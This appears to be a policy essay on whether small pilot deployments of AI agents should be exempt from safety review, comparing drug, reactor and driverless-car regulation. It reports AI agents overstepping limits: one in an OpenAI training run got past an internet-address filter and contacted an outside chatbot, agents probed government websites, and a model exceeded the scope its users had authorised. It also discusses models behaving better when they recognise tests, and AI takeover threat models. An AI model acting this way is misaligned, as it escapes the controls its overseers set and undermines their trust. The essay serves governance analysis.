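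The FDA has 30 days to object before a new pill can be given to even one American volunteer, but software that renews prescriptions for 190 existing medicines reached patients without any federal review. The medicines are familiar, which justifies some of the difference, but the software is unfamiliar.

### OpenAI's pauses and restarts

OpenAI also stopped and restarted work several times in August and September 2026, under its own conditions for proceeding. Reuters reported that on 7 August the company said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra would reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, and paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. *Path to Astra* describes a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares OpenAI's latest models for release. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August.

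About three weeks after that restart, OpenAI had another failure. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run got past a filter on internet addresses on 20 September and sent queries to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

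On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope its users had authorised.

These decisions are evidence that a developer will make real sacrifices to stop, and the shelved release shows that a review can block a finished product. But in each case OpenAI chose the criterion, collected the evidence and judged it. Only the company can apply a criterion like "when we are confident." Outsiders learned of the shelving from a newspaper, so they cannot tell how often the model exceeded its scope or what rate would have been acceptable. Cruise's regulators, by contrast, knew which video to ask for, though they had trouble getting it.

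### Who decides, and what happens if nobody does

The gates differ most in the last column of this table.

| Gate | Evidence | Who judges it | If nobody decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First human trial of a drug | Laboratory data, usually from animals, and a dosing plan | The FDA and an ethics committee | The trial may start after 30 days, if the committee has approved it |
| Testing to deployment of driverless cars in California | Test record and the company's certifications | The DMV, and the utilities commission for paid rides | The company goes on testing |
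| Fuelling a test reactor | Final safety analysis and readiness review | The Department of Energy | The reactor stays without fuel |
| Unsupervised renewals in Utah | 250 reviewed prescriptions per class | Doctors review the cases, under the company's agreement with the state | Renewals become automatic once the count is reached |
| OpenAI's return to training | The company's own findings about its safeguards | OpenAI | Training stays paused |

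Letting the next stage begin unless the regulator objects suits cases where the regulator is competent but slow and the applicant would otherwise wait for years. It relies on someone at the regulator reading the file in time. Requiring approval first is safer when the next stage is hard to reverse, as when fuel is loaded into a reactor.

### Pilots that never end

A company can also move gradually from a pilot to general release without passing a formal review. Tesla began giving its "Full Self-Driving Beta" software to a few hundred customers in October 2020 and expanded access through a series of updates. By November 2022 any North American buyer of the option could have it, though it was still called a beta. No regulator had to approve any of these steps. Tesla had told the DMV that a human driver was always responsible, so the state did not treat the cars as autonomous vehicles needing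 a testing permit. In February 2023 Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars to correct how the software behaved at junctions.

The reactor pilot may also become permanent. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Launching into tomorrow*, the department's Nuclear Energy Launch Pad "extends and expands" the pilot, and *NRIC Adds 13 Projects to Nuclear Energy Launch Pad* (Patel, 2026) reports that 13 more projects joined in August. In November Oklo (2026) announced that the department had cleared the Groves-1 reactor for unrestricted operations so that it could become a platform for research, testing and training. That change, at least, required a decision, since the reactor first had to pass a final hold point.

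The FDA can approve a drug for a serious disease on early signs of benefit and require a further trial afterwards. It approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, this way in 2011. The further trial showed in 2019 that the drug did not work, but the FDA did not withdraw the approval until 2023. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA the power to require that the further trial be under way before it grants such an approval.

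Repeatedly testing the results of a pilot as it is extended can mislead the company running it. Suppose the agent is no better than the firms' old way of working, and the company tests for a difference at the usual 5% level. A single test at the end has a 5% chance of finding a difference that does not exist. If the company tests the accumulated data after each of five extensions and stops at the first significant result, the chance rises to about 14%, and with ten tests to about 19%. Designers of drug trials correct for this by fixing the number of tests in advance and requiring stronger evidence at each one.

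A trial can also grow without more users. Michelle Mello of Stanford, writing about Utah, warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor substantially changes a tool after an institution has adopted it, and the new version doesn't get the scrutiny the first one did. Doctronic could reach 250 reviewed prescriptions in a class with one version of its software and then switch to another. The company was discussing its system with officials in Texas, Arizona and Missouri before Utah had any results.

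A gate that dealt with these problems for the 20 firms could fit on a page. The company would write down the agent's version, its permissions and the firms taking part. The agent would switch off on day 60 unless a named executive signed an extension, which could happen only once. Any unauthorised action outside a firm's own systems would stop the trial at all 20 firms, and a new model or permission would restart the 60-day count. Someone outside the product team would receive the logs as they were written, rather than rely on the team's summary.

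Companies would probably resist the switch-off more than any other part. By day 60 some of the firms will have reorganised their work around the agent, and satisfied customers as well as the sales department will be asking for an extension.

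## Should pilots be exempt? The arguments, premise by premise

The difficulty of switching off a technology that people rely on is older than AI. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Governments can easily change a technology's course while it is new, but at that stage they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, change has become slow and expensive. Genus and Stirling complain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that writers on innovation often cite this dilemma but seldom engage closely with the rest of his work.

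Collingridge's remedy was to prefer technologies whose mistakes people can find quickly and correct cheaply. He listed long lead times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on special infrastructure as signs that a technology would be hard to correct. Both sides in the argument over pilots can use this. A small trial is the cheap, correctable step he recommended, but it is also when a technology starts to gain the users and investors who later resist its removal.

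By these signs, the agent in the 20-firm example is easy to correct, since engineers can alter it in days and any firm can drop it. The model underneath is much harder to correct because training takes months and ties up huge data centres. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects the largest training runs to cost billions of dollars. The company could abandon the agent on day 60 with little loss but would be far more reluctant to abandon the model.

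Supporters of an exemption argue that a small trial does little harm, that it provides information a review cannot, that fully reviewing the trial wastes time and expert effort, and that a full review will happen before general release anyway.

### A small trial does little harm

If every task carries the same small chance of a mistake, 10,000 tasks produce a hundredth as many mistakes as a million. The company could probably afford to compensate everyone its trial harmed, but might not be able to if the same fault reached all its customers at once. Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, traces this reasoning to the philosopher Karl Popper, who wanted reformers to experiment in a limited part of society and learn from their errors.

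This is right about the total harm, but it leaves out the risk to each person. Only six men took TGN1412, but each ran a far higher risk than someone taking an established medicine. The first users of an AI agent face a milder version of the same problem, because they use it before some of its faults are fixed. Medical ethics protects research subjects however few they are. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for research on people, puts their rights and interests above the knowledge a study would produce.

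The claim therefore works best for mistakes that do little harm to each person affected. A customer who gets the wrong delivery date loses little, but a claimant whose benefits stop for a month loses a great deal, even if this happens to only a few people.

### A trial teaches what a review cannot

OpenAI makes the strongest version of this argument in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company once expected AI to leap suddenly from toy problems to changing the world, which would justify treating each system with far more caution than its apparent abilities called for. It now expects a series of steps, in which developers learn to make the next system safe by watching people use the current one, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

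OpenAI's later experience partly supports this. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use revealed failures that pre-deployment tests had missed, and that the company paused access and improved the safeguards before restoring it.

OpenAI cites its decision to hold back GPT-2 as an example of the older, more cautious approach. Fortune (2025) reports that Miles Brundage, formerly the company's head of policy research, praised most of the post but accused OpenAI of rewriting history. GPT-2 is an odd example of caution without learning, since OpenAI learned from releasing the model gradually.

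Van de Poel agrees that only use can reveal some of a technology's effects. He calls a technology experimental when people have too little experience of operating it to judge its benefits and risks. Google Glass was experimental in this sense, but a new bridge of a familiar design is not. He regards introducing such a technology as an experiment on society and sets 16 conditions for doing it responsibly. One is that developers have already used the other reasonable ways to learn about the risks, such as laboratory tests. Others require monitoring and a willingness to change or stop the experiment.

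Laboratory tests should therefore come before the pilot. Suppose a week in the laboratory would show that the agent obeys instructions hidden in emails. Learning this from the 20 firms instead would harm some of their customers and teach the company nothing extra. The trial is worth its risks for questions that the laboratory can't answer, such as whether the firms' staff stop checking the agent's work after a month. The value of real use is a reason to start a pilot with some questions open, but it doesn't justify skipping the week in the laboratory.

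### Review costs time and experts

Aaron Wildavsky, an American political scientist, argued in 1988 that efforts to foresee and prevent risks often weaken people's ability to cope with risks they did not foresee. Reviewers may also concentrate on the wrong dangers. Van de Poel mentions "grey goo", the idea that tiny self-copying robots could consume the planet, which drew attention away from more likely problems with nanotechnology.

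A full review before the pilot also causes delay. If the review takes 30 days and the pilot 60, doing one after the other takes 90 days, while doing them together takes 60 and lets the reviewers use the pilot's early results.

The shortage of experts is an even better argument for waiting, since outside evaluators are already short of time. Suppose one pilot in five leads to a product on general sale. If every pilot needs a full review, experts carry out five reviews for each product that goes on sale, compared with one if they review only those products. Much of this saving is possible without an exemption, though, if the five pilots use the same model and one set of capability tests covers them all.

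Whether a review before the trial is worth its cost depends on the harm it might prevent. It is worthwhile if it costs less than

d × n × p × H,

where n is the number of tasks in the trial, p is the chance that a task ends in a serious failure, H is the cost of one such failure, and d is the share of these failures that the review would prevent. Take 10,000 tasks, a failure rate of one in 100,000 and a review that prevents half the failures. The review is then worth up to 5% of H. If a failure means that a firm loses a week's correspondence, at a cost of $20,000, the review is worth $1,000, and few reviews are that cheap. If a failure could shut down a chain of hospitals at a cost of $1 billion, it is worth $50 million.

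Nobody knows p for a new agent, and the sum should also include what future customers lose from a delay. But the two answers differ by a factor of 50,000 because of H alone, and an exemption for small trials depends only on n.

### The full review comes later anyway

Most drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, which supporters can cite as evidence that a product can still be rejected late. But many of those drugs don't work, and dropping a failed drug is easier for a company than dropping an agent that customers like.

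What triggers the later review also matters. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Amazon's policy that models "may not be publicly released unless safeguards are applied". A preview for 20 chosen firms may not count as a public release. The policy closes most of this gap by also requiring that, before any deployment, models be evaluated and senior leaders approve the measures against critical dangers. But Amazon interprets the policy itself, and the assessment found no clear mention of people appointed to challenge management's decisions about risk.

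Restricted products such as Mythos 5 may never reach general release, so a promise to review them later is reliable only if the rule requires the company to finish the review by a set date or by the time the product reaches a set number of users.

### Harm that does not grow with the number of users

Opponents of an exemption start with capable agents, whose worst failures can be just as bad with one customer as with a million.

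Supporters can rightly reply that a small trial still makes the worst outcomes less likely. If the agent breaks into an outside computer on one task in 100,000, the pilot would probably end without a break-in, while general use would cause break-ins every day.

The benefit disappears if the fault is common. An agent that breaks out on one task in 100 is almost certain to do so during the pilot, but testing finds common faults easily. About 460 tests would have a 99% chance of showing a fault that occurs once in 100 tasks, provided that the tests resemble the real work and the model doesn't behave better because it recognises them. A short review therefore finds common faults before they harm anyone, and a small trial limits how many times rare ones occur.

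### The trial as the first dangerous act

Some people think a sufficiently capable AI system could do irreversible harm the first time it fails. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* compares such a system to Mars Observer, a probe NASA lost in 1993. Fuel vapour had leaked and built up over eleven months in zero gravity, and no test on Earth could have reproduced those conditions exactly. Engineers had learned a lot from earlier probes, but not enough to save this one, and they could not retrieve it for repairs.

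*A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which discusses a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, contains a related argument. Researchers can try to imitate in a laboratory the situation of an AI that has a real chance to betray people. But they need a theory of how the AI thinks to know whether the imitation is good, and nobody has tested such a theory. If this is right, a pilot with 20 firms that turns up no problems is very weak evidence about what the system would do if it could take power, because the pilot never gave it the chance.

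*On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* states this worry more precisely. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend. The critical try comes when AI systems first have a decisive strategic advantage, roughly the ability to kill or disempower everyone if they tried. The essay discusses whether such a moment has to occur.

In a reply quoted by a commenter on *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks Yudkowsky confuses having to succeed on the first critical try with being unable to learn anything before it. Christiano expects experiments and trial and error to teach a great deal. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book says they leave three questions open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds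 the first superhuman system.

The last question matters most for pilots. If many weaker systems come first and resemble their successors, piloting them will provide useful lessons. But Christiano's argument is about learning before the critical try, so it doesn't support exempting a trial that might be the critical one. Even OpenAI accepts that a model's risks might come to outweigh its benefits. The company might then confine the model to a restricted environment or trusted users, or release only the tools it had made.

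Scientific research has raised a similar question. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, discusses three cases in which some experts feared an experiment might cause a catastrophe: early genetic engineering, work to make dangerous flu viruses more transmissible, and new particle colliders. The authorities assessed the risks, and the two kinds of biological research paused in the meantime. The article tentatively counts these cases as successes, but acknowledges that so little was known that the good outcomes may have been luck. Control was easier because governments funded most of the work and the researchers knew one another. Frontier AI also has few developers, but private companies fund most of it.

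The fear of an irreversible first failure is a reason for strict rules on the most capable models, but it hardly applies to a pilot of an ordinary email assistant. It also supports Marius Hobbhahn's point that a review just before the first customer gets access may come too late. Belfield proposes that developers assess the risks before starting a large training run, and that regulators might eventually have to approve the run, as they do for some biological experiments and rocket launches.

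### Splitting

Suppose a rule exempts trials with up to 25 firms for up to 60 days. A company could run six trials of 20 firms each in a year, one after another. If it did this with ten versions of the agent under different names, 1,200 firms could use the agent without any review.

Supporters can reply that every rule with a boundary creates this temptation. If companies had to test every new model before any outside release, they would be tempted to call a new model an update of an old one, or to call their first customers evaluators. A regulator could also fix the problem fairly easily by adding up all the firms using agents built on the same model, as the EPA does with test plots.

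Some companies also have good reasons to run many small trials. Collingridge took much of his thinking from the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who thought people should make policy through a series of small changes because they can never foresee enough to plan a large one. It is good practice to run a second trial to test a fix for a fault found in the first. If the second trial uses the same agent and permissions and addresses no new question, it is probably splitting.

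### Investment during the trial

Opponents also argue that once a company has signed up customers, hired sales staff and told its investors about an agent, it will not give the agent up. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes how interest groups form around a technology and then obstruct efforts to control it. Genus and Stirling argue that competition adds to the pressure, because rivals trying to perfect the same technology stop considering alternatives.

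*The Need for Governance by Experimentation*, which applies van de Poel's approach to biofuels, points out that calling something an experiment implies that people can cancel, adjust or withdraw from it. A trial that nobody can realistically cancel is therefore an ordinary launch.

The best reply is to compare the trial with the alternative. If each firm must spend $100,000 to return to its old way of working, stopping after 60 days costs the 20 firms $2 million. If the company discovers the problem after selling the agent to 50,000 firms, the same repair costs $5 billion. Even then, it is sometimes possible to regain control. *Social Control of Technological Risks* notes that controls caught up after people had put millions of dirty cars on the road, though this works only where the damage builds up slowly enough. A full review before the trial doesn't avoid the problem either, because a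 company that has spent months passing a review has one more reason to go ahead.

Collingridge's advice to keep options open suggests requiring each firm to keep its old process working during the trial, with staff who can take over from the agent the next day. The firms would pay for both the old process and the agent for 60 days, and some would refuse to take part, but those that joined could leave the trial easily.

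### People who never agreed

The 20 firms chose to take part, but their customers, suppliers and most of their employees did not. *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* applies van de Poel's framework to workplaces, where new technology often has effects that its designers didn't intend. An employee who has to work with the agent because a manager signed a contract can't easily withdraw without changing jobs.

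Van de Poel explains why individual consent is hard to apply here. Developers may be unable to find everyone the technology might affect. Even if they could, requiring everyone to agree would let any one person block something that greatly benefits others. People also can't give informed consent to risks nobody knows about. He discusses a proposal from an engineering ethics textbook by Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger, in which a representative group consents for everyone with similar concerns. If the group must be unanimous, a single member can still block the experiment, and if a majority is enough, it is doubtful whether this is still consent.

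Van de Poel's framework replaces individual consent with several conditions. A democratically legitimate body must approve the experiment, and the people affected must be informed, able to influence it and able to withdraw. The other conditions are protection for vulnerable people, a fair distribution of risks and benefits, and compensation for irreversible harm.

A pilot with no prior review could meet van de Poel's conditions about growing gradually and expecting some benefit. It would fail his condition about using other ways of learning first, and no democratic body would have approved it. But he doesn't offer the conditions as a checklist, and he accepts that stronger moral reasons can override any of them.

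Supporters can answer that firms don't ask customers for consent before changing their software or letting a trainee answer the phone. General release and safety reviews don't involve customers' consent either, so the objection applies to AI products generally. This answer is good when the agent's mistakes are like a trainee's, but weaker when the company is running the trial because it expects to find faults it can't predict. In that case, the firms could at least tell people they are dealing with an agent on trial and give them a person to contact instead.

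### Positions in between

One compromise is to scale the review to the trial, using d × n × p × H as a rough guide. Regulators could also let a company add a risk if it has reduced risk elsewhere by at least as much, a principle from established risk management that Ziosi and colleagues describe. The company might let its agent make payments, for example, if it cut the trial from 20 firms to five. They warn, however, that AI risks as different as cyberattacks and discrimination are hard to add together. Scaling also relies on the company's own estimate of the harm, which is least reliable for a new model. A regulator could therefore require a minimum set of tests for any new model, however small the trial.

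An exemption could also depend on containment instead of size, as it does for microbes tested in a suitable greenhouse. Reviewers would check only that the containment works, which is usually quicker than assessing everything the agent might do inside it. The failures of 2026 are a strong reason for someone other than the developer to do this check.

Even good containment limits what the company can learn. *Editors' Overview*, which introduces a collection on experiments with new technologies, reports Kroes's argument that control in the scientific sense loses its usual meaning once an experiment includes people and institutions. Staff at the 20 firms, for instance, could paste the agent's advice into a message to anyone. The overview also describes Schiaffonati's distinction between control by anticipating problems and control that people exercise once a technology is in use. An exemption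 based on containment would need both, with limits set in advance and someone monitoring the pilot who can tighten them.

Under a third compromise, the company would write one assessment of the whole programme, from the first firm to general sale, and update it at each stage. This deals with splitting, because every trial belongs to the same programme. But the first version would have to describe the effects of general release when the company knows least about them, so it would contain a lot of guesses. The updates could also become a formality. Ziosi and colleagues note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models asks developers to leave a safety margin for later gains in capability, weak testing and ways round the safeguards. They add that developers often leave it out. With a margin, the company would need a new assessment only for a change to the agent that used up the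 margin.

The lightest option is to register every trial and give public notice. The Declaration of Helsinki requires researchers to register medical studies in a public database and publish the results. Van de Poel lists both duties when he compares codes for medical research, but his 16 conditions include no equivalent of either. Both would be easy to apply to AI pilots. A company could publish the model's name, the number of participating firms, the agent's permissions, the end date and the question it wants to answer, and later publish the results.

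Registration would let outsiders count trials and notice splitting, and would make it harder for a company to forget about a trial that went badly, but it would not stop a dangerous trial. Companies would object that it reveals unreleased products to competitors, though a regulator could delay publishing the most sensitive details. The names of the firms could stay private so that attackers don't learn whose email the agent can read.

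### Four rules and twenty firms

The table applies four rules to the 20-firm trial. It treats M-25-21, the budget office's memo, as if it applied to companies, and sets the numerical threshold at 100 firms. Step-by-step consent follows the EU's rules on engineered organisms, with one consent for the trial and another for general sale. The last rule is based on what Belfield calls release gate regulation, in which independent evaluators test a model and regulators decide whether the developer may deploy it. He means this only for potentially high-risk models, and the table assumes the agent's model is one.

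| Risk | M-25-21 exemption | Exemption below 100 firms | Step-by-step consent | Testing before any outside release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent often gives customers wrong information | Partly catches: staff training and monitoring, where practicable | Misses | Catches, if the assessment covers customers | Partly catches: misses errors peculiar to one firm |
| The agent breaks into outside computers | Misses, unless the company finds a test practicable | Misses | Catches, if the authority has the expertise | Catches, if testers include the agent's tools |
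| A serious failure occurs once in 100,000 tasks | Misses | Misses | Probably misses | Probably misses |
| The company adds 20 firms every two months | Misses | Misses, unless the rule adds them up | Catches: growth beyond the plan needs new consent | Misses |
| Firms depend on the agent by day 60 | Misses | Misses | Partly catches: an outside authority decides on general sale | Misses |
| Customers don't know about the trial | Partly catches: notice and opt-out where possible | Misses | Partly catches: the authority may consult the public | Misses |
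| Agents escape during the company's own tests | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| *Wait before the first firm starts* | *Time to get a certificate* | *None* | *Up to 90 days, or longer if the authority pauses the clock* | *Perhaps weeks, or very little if testers have already examined the model* |

Step-by-step consent catches the most problems, but it needs an authority with enough experts to judge the application. CAISSI could not judge applications for many trials on its present budget. The wait for consent is also longer than the trial, and the two together would take five months, far longer than the whole GPT-5.6 preview.

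Testing before release is good at finding the dangerous abilities a model brings to every trial, but it often misses harms that depend on how the firms use the agent. The memo's exemption catches few problems, but it requires a named official to certify the trial, so there is someone to question if the trial goes wrong.

The numerical threshold misses everything that happens before the trial starts. But it takes little work to administer, and a company can tell in a minute whether it applies. That may be enough for a tool that only shows drafts to its user, where a single mistake does little harm and the user can correct it. For the 20-firm agent, a threshold based on permissions would be more useful. It would require a review for any agent that can run code or write to outsiders, however many customers the agent had.

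The four rules don't cover escapes during the company's own tests because they apply only once someone outside the company is due to use the system. Belfield proposes an assessment before training, which would be early enough to cover those tests. He would apply it to models whose training would use more than a set amount of computing power, currently about 10^26 operations, because developers often don't know what a model can do until they have trained it.
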